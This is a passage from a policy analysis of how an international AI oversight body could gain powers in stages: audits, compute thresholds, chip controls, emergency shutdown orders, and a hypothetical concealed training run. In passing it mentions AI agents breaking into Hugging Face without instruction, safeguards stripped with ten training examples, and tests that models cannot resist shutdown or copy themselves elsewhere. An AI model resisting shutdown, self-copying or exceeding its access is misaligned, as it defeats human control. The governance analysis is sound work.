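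Information Age also reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft showed off similar tools around the time Anthropic released and later withdrew its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed people. If a company withdraws a model, for whatever reason, its customers and rivals may not be without similar capabilities for long.

The same payoffs show the weakness of a coercive body that does not cover everyone. If only one developer faces the penalty, it waits and gets 0 while its rival releases and gets 5. A government that expects its own companies to face the penalty alone will refuse to join. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he heard President Trump saying the only thing that mattered was beating China. Michael Kratsios, who directs White House science and technology policy, told the UN that the speed of AI progress was no reason to restrict it with new structures of global governance.

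Supporters of coercion reply that members could deny outsiders the chips they need, as Belfield's chip agreement would. This might work against a small state, but it would not work against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. The argument from competition therefore depends more on American support than on a strong treaty text.

### Would developers become too strong to regulate?

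Governments may find it harder to restrain AI companies as their economies come to depend on them. Leaders and officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal described the United States as reluctant to confront the risks of a technology that was driving its stock markets and growth. Ten years from now, ordering a major developer to stop work might disrupt hospitals, banks and pension funds, so the body's members would hesitate to support the order.

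The American directive of June 2026, which Anthropic obeyed within hours, is evidence that a government with legal control over a company can still act quickly if it wants to. But an international body would have no such control of its own. It would have to rely on the company's government, which might become less willing to use its control on the body's behalf.

Early coercion could also entrench the companies and countries that lead today. A country behind in AI would have the same reason to distrust a cap on training that the Soviet Union had to distrust the Baruch Plan. The body's founders would have to decide whether countries below the cap could catch up to it, and whether the leaders had to stop using models that already exceeded it.

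A related fear is that a weak body would make people feel safe without making them safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues note, but voters who hear that an international agency has tested a model may not read such warnings. A coercive body would have the same problem, and perhaps a worse one, because if it had the power to stop a model and did not use it, the public and the courts could take that as approval.

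### What powers the proposals ask for

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require strict oversight of AI development above a threshold of computing power. Developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Many of these institutes already exist, but Britain's, for example, cannot demand to see a model, so the government would have to change the law before the institute could take part.

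Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. Those that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at the higher figure. Some proposals add further limits. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ operations and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

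Any power to pause development also requires a rule about who must prove what, and that rule could matter as much as the power itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions. Luca Righetti, who studies AI evaluations, assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, and he wants tests clear enough to convince the public. He notes that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers supply "affirmative evidence of safety". With today's poor tests, a body that had to prove danger could rarely stop anyone, while one that demanded proof of safety might stop every model above the threshold.

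Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would rely less on tests of finished models. Chips would have built-in limits on how much computation they could perform for a training run. A global register would track chips and their owners, and sellers would have to check their customers. Governments would control exports, license the use of chips and set production quotas. Regulators could seize illegal chips and fine data centres. The plan would prevent some violations outright, which fits the argument from irreversible harm. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready and that the political will may not exist.

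Most of those mechanisms come from earlier work by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 the institute published its own draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban very large training runs and research that brought superintelligence closer, and would track chips to verify compliance. Of these plans, it is the most demanding for governments, because it would halt the most advanced work from the start rather than after an audit found a problem.

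In October 2026 more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI. The recommendations that dpa-AFX quotes from it are milder, although some reports presented the letter as a similar demand. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) used "enforce" in its headline. The scientists want developers to keep models with hacking abilities off outside networks by default. They also want an international body to set standards for connecting such models more safely and to record containment failures.

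The strongest requirement in those recommendations is that developers "must" report security incidents involving a failure of containment, and the body would eventually make the reports public. That amounts to compulsory reporting, the mildest of the powers that a party has no right to refuse. The scientists do not ask for a power to inspect laboratories, fine companies or halt training, and they do not say what would happen to a developer that kept an incident secret.

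The scientists' modest request fits their account of the problem. According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, their letter describes some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But they also consider voluntary commitments insufficient and, according to the CNA report, ask for independent oversight of frontier models. Governments would have to decide whether that oversight included a right of entry.

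| Proposal | What developers would have to do | How the body or its members could compel them |
|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Accept audits above a threshold of computing power | Pause development |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' "Pause Button" | Keep training below a limit | Built-in chip limits, licences, export controls, quotas, seizures and fines |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Stop very large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Legal bans, backed by checks on chips |
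| October 2026 letter | Isolate models with hacking abilities and report failures | Compulsory reporting, with no penalty named |

### Enforce existing law first?

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, wants coercion but not a new global body. When Støre and his allies launched their call in September, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, warned that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argued that politicians were losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. The EU and the US government could already restrain those companies, he said, by enforcing European law and laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable for harm. He told reporters that the irresponsible conduct would soon stop if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions (cash.ch).

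His proposal makes the argument from speed a reason not to create a new international body, because the European Commission already has staff, a legal right to information and the power to fine. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA. She has also promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, Uuk reports, so she does not treat the Act as a substitute for one.

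Existing law may be weaker than Spielkamp suggests. The AI Act limits fines to 3% of turnover, so only a company with a turnover above about €33 billion could face a fine of €1 billion. Laws against computer attacks usually require intent, and nobody had instructed OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at the company knew enough to be responsible. Civil claims would be easier to bring, but damages for an incident that did limited harm might be too small to worry a large developer.

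European and American law also can't reach a developer that works and sells elsewhere. If Chinese developers built the most dangerous models, only China's government could enforce rules against them directly, and foreign governments could only restrict trade or seek an agreement with Beijing. For the American companies involved in the 2026 incidents, however, a prosecutor or regulator could test Spielkamp's claim without waiting for a treaty.

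## How could a founding mandate add powers in stages?

Governments that cannot agree whether an AI body should begin with monitoring or coercion could write a charter that starts with monitoring and specifies when stronger powers take effect. Members would accept every stage by ratifying the charter, so the later powers would not need a new treaty. Founders would still have to agree on who decides when each stage begins, and on what basis.

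### Dates, thresholds and optional protocols

Founders can set a date for a power to begin, as EU legislators did for the power to fine AI developers. But because the date is set in advance, the power may begin before the body has staff who can use it, or long after a dangerous model appears. Companies also have a reason to spend the waiting period lobbying for a delay.

A capability threshold brings a power into effect when AI systems reach a measured level. Whoever maintains the measure has much of the authority. Scholefield and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave that job to the Commerce Secretary, while a stricter California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, gave it to a state agency. Some proposals use words such as "unacceptable risk" instead of a number, which leaves even more to the judgment of the person applying them.

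A test agreed in advance would be harder to dispute. Righetti gives the example of a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Founders could name such a trial in the charter, so that a clear result would start the next stage. But the trial might take months, and developers could release several models in that time.

A threshold based on computing power is quicker to apply but easier to evade. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Training on that scale would fall below any plausible threshold.

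*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a moving threshold. It borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and would tighten requirements when AI capabilities advance unusually fast and relax them in calmer periods. This is partly meant to stop developers from designing models to stay just below a fixed threshold. The paper acknowledges that its index cannot distinguish a competitive race from ordinary progress, but says the measure bank regulators use has a similar fault. Members might find such a rule hard to accept because they could not know how strict it would become.

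An incident can also trigger new powers if the body's staff or an expert panel judges it serious enough. This works only if somebody notices and reports the incident, and the powers may still come too late. Biometric Update describes a November 2026 paper by Federico Fusco, who argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any reportable incident occurs. He proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator, assess the risks and limit who can use the model's most dangerous cyber capabilities.

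An optional protocol lets each state decide whether to accept the stronger power. The early European human rights clauses worked this way, and so does the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Founders can agree on such a protocol quickly because it binds only the states that accept it, but the states with the leading AI developers may never sign.

### National regulators and emergency orders

A charter can leave penalties to national regulators, which already have authority over the companies. The international body would send its evidence to the regulator in the developer's country. Belfield suggests that governments halt training runs that developers failed to report, and punish the developers and data centres according to their culpability. This arrangement fails if the government wants to protect its company, so the charter could give the regulator a deadline, after which the international body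 could act itself.

That further power could be limited to suspending a single activity for a short time. California provided a possible example on 18 November 2026, when it published recommendations for stronger AI safety law (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the proposal, state officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed and investigate afterwards.

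The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan adds that the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not contain the problem. Developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. According to the recommendations, though, models already running on other people's servers are hard to stop. California does not yet have the power to step in, because the recommendations need legislation. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that another recommendation would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

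The American directive of June 2026 had few of these limits, and Anthropic could not confine the shutdown to the foreign nationals officials had targeted. A "least restrictive" rule would require officials to check first whether the company can carry out a narrow order. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) responded to the shutdown by calling for options between those extremes.

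An emergency order that stays in force until the danger has passed can last too long, because no official wants to declare a model safe and be wrong. With a fixed limit, those who want to continue the order must justify it again. In an outline for legislation published on 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams. This would suspend one activity for a known time without requiring anyone to prove danger. Critics such as Congressman Greg Casar think slowing down is not enough and want a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

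### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would check whether each jurisdiction had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. Member states would then refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them.

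To gain a certificate, a government might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer and would have to report customers training frontier models.

National regulators would inspect companies, which would keep foreign officials away from the leading developers' secrets and so make the plan easier for those developers' governments to accept. A small country without its own experts could ask the international organisation to monitor companies for it, but would still impose any penalty itself.

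Trade restrictions could be voluntary at first. After some lead time, members would have to write them into national law to keep their own certificates. The restrictions would follow automatically when a country lost its certificate, so governments would have to gather support to avoid punishing a violator, whereas they normally have to gather support before they can punish one.

The main danger Trager and colleagues identify is that a country with a large market might leave. Others might then drop their restrictions to keep trading with it, and the departures could spread. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which products contained AI from an uncertified country, since software crosses borders more easily than aircraft or chips. The plan excludes military AI.

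The evidence for the approach comes from similar bodies. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though Trager and colleagues accept that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. They also point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft and engines must explain much of that fall, so the figures are weak evidence of what certification achieved.

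Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the scheme and rely on trade to attract others. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made a related proposal in October 2026, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted pre-release tests and independent audits. The plan could begin without American or Chinese approval if the companies valued those markets enough to comply.

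*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends a different order, in which countries first regulate cloud providers at home, then enforce export controls together, and negotiate treaty verification last. The paper compares this with nuclear governance, which it says moved from US–Soviet agreements to the NPT. The comparison is weak because the two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the NPT had taken effect. The practical argument is better. Governments can already require cloud providers to identify their customers, and waiting for a treaty would leave developers unsupervised.

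### A graduated response for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. An order to the developer cannot stop people from using copies they already have, so Gomes would place the controls in the chips that run the models.

New chips would produce signed records of large training runs without revealing the model or its data, and would regularly report that they were following the rules. If a chip missed a report, its capabilities would be restricted, but it would not shut down at once. An international body would look more closely if computing activity did not match the operator's declaration, a credible outsider reported a violation, scheduled records failed to arrive, or a training run exceeded an agreed threshold.

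The response would then become more severe in steps:

- After a first breach, the operator would have to correct the problem and accept closer monitoring.
- If the breach continued, the body would suspend the operator's certification, which would limit its connections to approved computing systems.
- After serious or repeated breaches, the body would refer the case to a multilateral enforcement body. States could respond with export controls or cut off access to shared computing power.

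These steps give an honest operator a chance to fix a mistake, and they reserve the strongest measures for states. But Gomes does not specify how long a breach must continue before the next step. Researchers are also still working out how to verify total training computation on a large scale. Chips already in use would remain outside the system for years, and a determined violator would have good reason to buy them.

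### A concealed training run under three charters

This case and its numbers are hypothetical. An AI oversight body has 30 member states, and developers must notify it before they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer in a member state secretly starts a run on 50,000 chips, which together perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The run will pass the threshold on day 58 and finish on day 120, after about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations. On day 30, an employee sends the body a copy of the training schedule.

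Under a monitoring-only charter, the staff ask the developer for an explanation within 30 days. On day 60, the developer denies everything and declines a visit. The staff have one leaked document, which they cannot check. Members meet on day 90. Publishing a statement requires 16 votes, and they vote 18 to 9, with three abstentions, to announce that the developer has not answered their questions satisfactorily. Customers may complain and the developer's government may investigate, but the run finishes on day 120.

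A staged charter lets the staff demand records from the start, but allows inspections only if at least four of five independent experts agree that there are two separate pieces of evidence. In a hypothetical case, the staff demand electricity and chip records, which arrive seven days later. These show 50,000 chips working at full power in a hall that the data centre had reported as idle. On day 44, the experts vote four to one that the evidence is sufficient. Members then have a week to block the inspection, which would take 20 votes, but only 11 vote to block it. Inspectors enter on day 53, and by day 60 they have matched the chips' logs to a leaked schedule.

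The body sends the case to the national regulator, which has ten days to halt the run but does nothing. On day 70, with the run 58% complete, the body suspends it for 30 days. A court must hear the developer's challenge within ten days, and it upholds the order. The developer can resume on day 100 unless 16 members vote for an extension, so it has a reason to submit the missing notice and a risk assessment before then.

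Under a fully coercive charter, the body's director can order inspections, stop a run and impose fines without a vote. Inspectors arrive on day 32 and copy the logs. The director stops the run on day 34, when it is 28% complete, and fines the developer 3% of its annual turnover. The developer appeals, claiming that the run, which has used only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, would have stopped before the threshold. The case depends on whether the court believes the schedule.

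| | Monitoring only | Staged | Fully coercive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Leaked schedule | Schedule, electricity records and chip logs | Schedule and chip logs |
| Votes | 18 to 9 to publish | Experts 4 to 1; 11 members try to block, 20 needed | None |
| Deadlines | 30 days to reply, with no penalty for refusing | 7 days for records, 10 for the regulator, 10 for the court | Immediate access; no deadline for the appeal |
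| Consequence | Public statement on day 90; the run finishes | 30-day suspension from day 70 | Run stopped on day 34, and a fine |

The fully coercive body acts fastest but does the most harm if the employee is wrong. Suppose the schedule is a forgery and the data centre has correctly reported a lawful run. The staged body would learn this from the records on day 37 and close the case. The coercive body might stop the run before discovering the error. The monitoring body could do little damage beyond its statement, although an honest developer would still have trouble clearing its name.

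All three timelines depend on the developer's government letting the body work. If that government turned the inspectors away, members could refuse to sell the country more chips, but the chips for this run are already installed.

### When members block the next stage

An oversight body with a staged charter may never move past the first stage. Members can dispute whether an incident was serious enough to trigger the next stage, or refuse to accuse a powerful state, as the OPCW's unused challenge inspections suggest. Trager and colleagues object to referring AI violations to the UN Security Council partly because that process is highly politicised.

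The voting rule can matter more than the wording of the trigger. In the hypothetical case, 11 of the 30 members opposed the inspection. If the charter had required 20 votes to approve it, the other 19 members would have been too few. The inspection went ahead because the charter instead required 20 votes to block it. The WTO's reversed voting rule and the restored UN sanctions on Iran depended on a similar change.

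Opponents may then try to control who decides whether the trigger has been met. They could block the appointment of experts, as the United States blocked the appointment of the WTO's appeal judges. Founders could let experts stay in office until members replace them, or have an outside official fill vacancies after a deadline. Missed reports make better triggers than general phrases about danger, because experts need little judgement to see that a deadline has passed. But a developer that files false reports on time would not set off such a trigger.

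### When powers grow beyond what members accepted

The opposite risk is that a body uses its powers for purposes its members never approved. Gomes cites warnings that governments could use controls on chips to watch lawful research, weaken commercial competitors or cut off political opponents. Even allies may hesitate to buy chips that another country could switch off. As a safeguard, several parties would have to sign each order to a chip electronically before it took effect, and independent auditors would check a permanent record of every order.

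Expiry dates would make members reconsider a power at fixed intervals. They work badly if one state can veto renewal, which is how the joint UN–OPCW team in Syria ended. An ordinary majority could renew the power instead, and cases already open could continue under the old rules. The interval would also need to be long enough for the body to hire specialists, who may not join an inspectorate that could close within a year.

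Courts can stop a body from exceeding its charter, but only if they act quickly and can see the evidence. A judge who took six weeks to review a 30-day suspension would rule after it had ended. The charter could also tell judges how to treat its gaps. The International Court of Justice presumed that UN actions serving the UN's purposes were lawful. Founders who feared expansion could reverse that presumption by reserving any unlisted power to the members, but the body would then adapt more slowly to new kinds of AI.

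Members can also use the budget as a check by refusing to pay for work they did not authorise. Russia and its allies tried to block funding for the OPCW's investigators this way but lacked the votes. A country that pays much of the budget can do more damage by withholding its share, even when an investigation is lawful. Members could guarantee several years of funding for inspections and vote each year on funding for anything new.

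The last remedy is the right to leave. If withdrawal took effect at once, a government could leave on the day inspectors asked for access. A one-year notice period would last longer than the 120-day run in the example, and the charter could keep the departing member's duties in force until any open case was finished. A credible threat to leave also discourages the body from overreaching. But countries with large AI industries can make this threat most credibly, so the body may become most cautious with the members whose developers it most needs to inspect.
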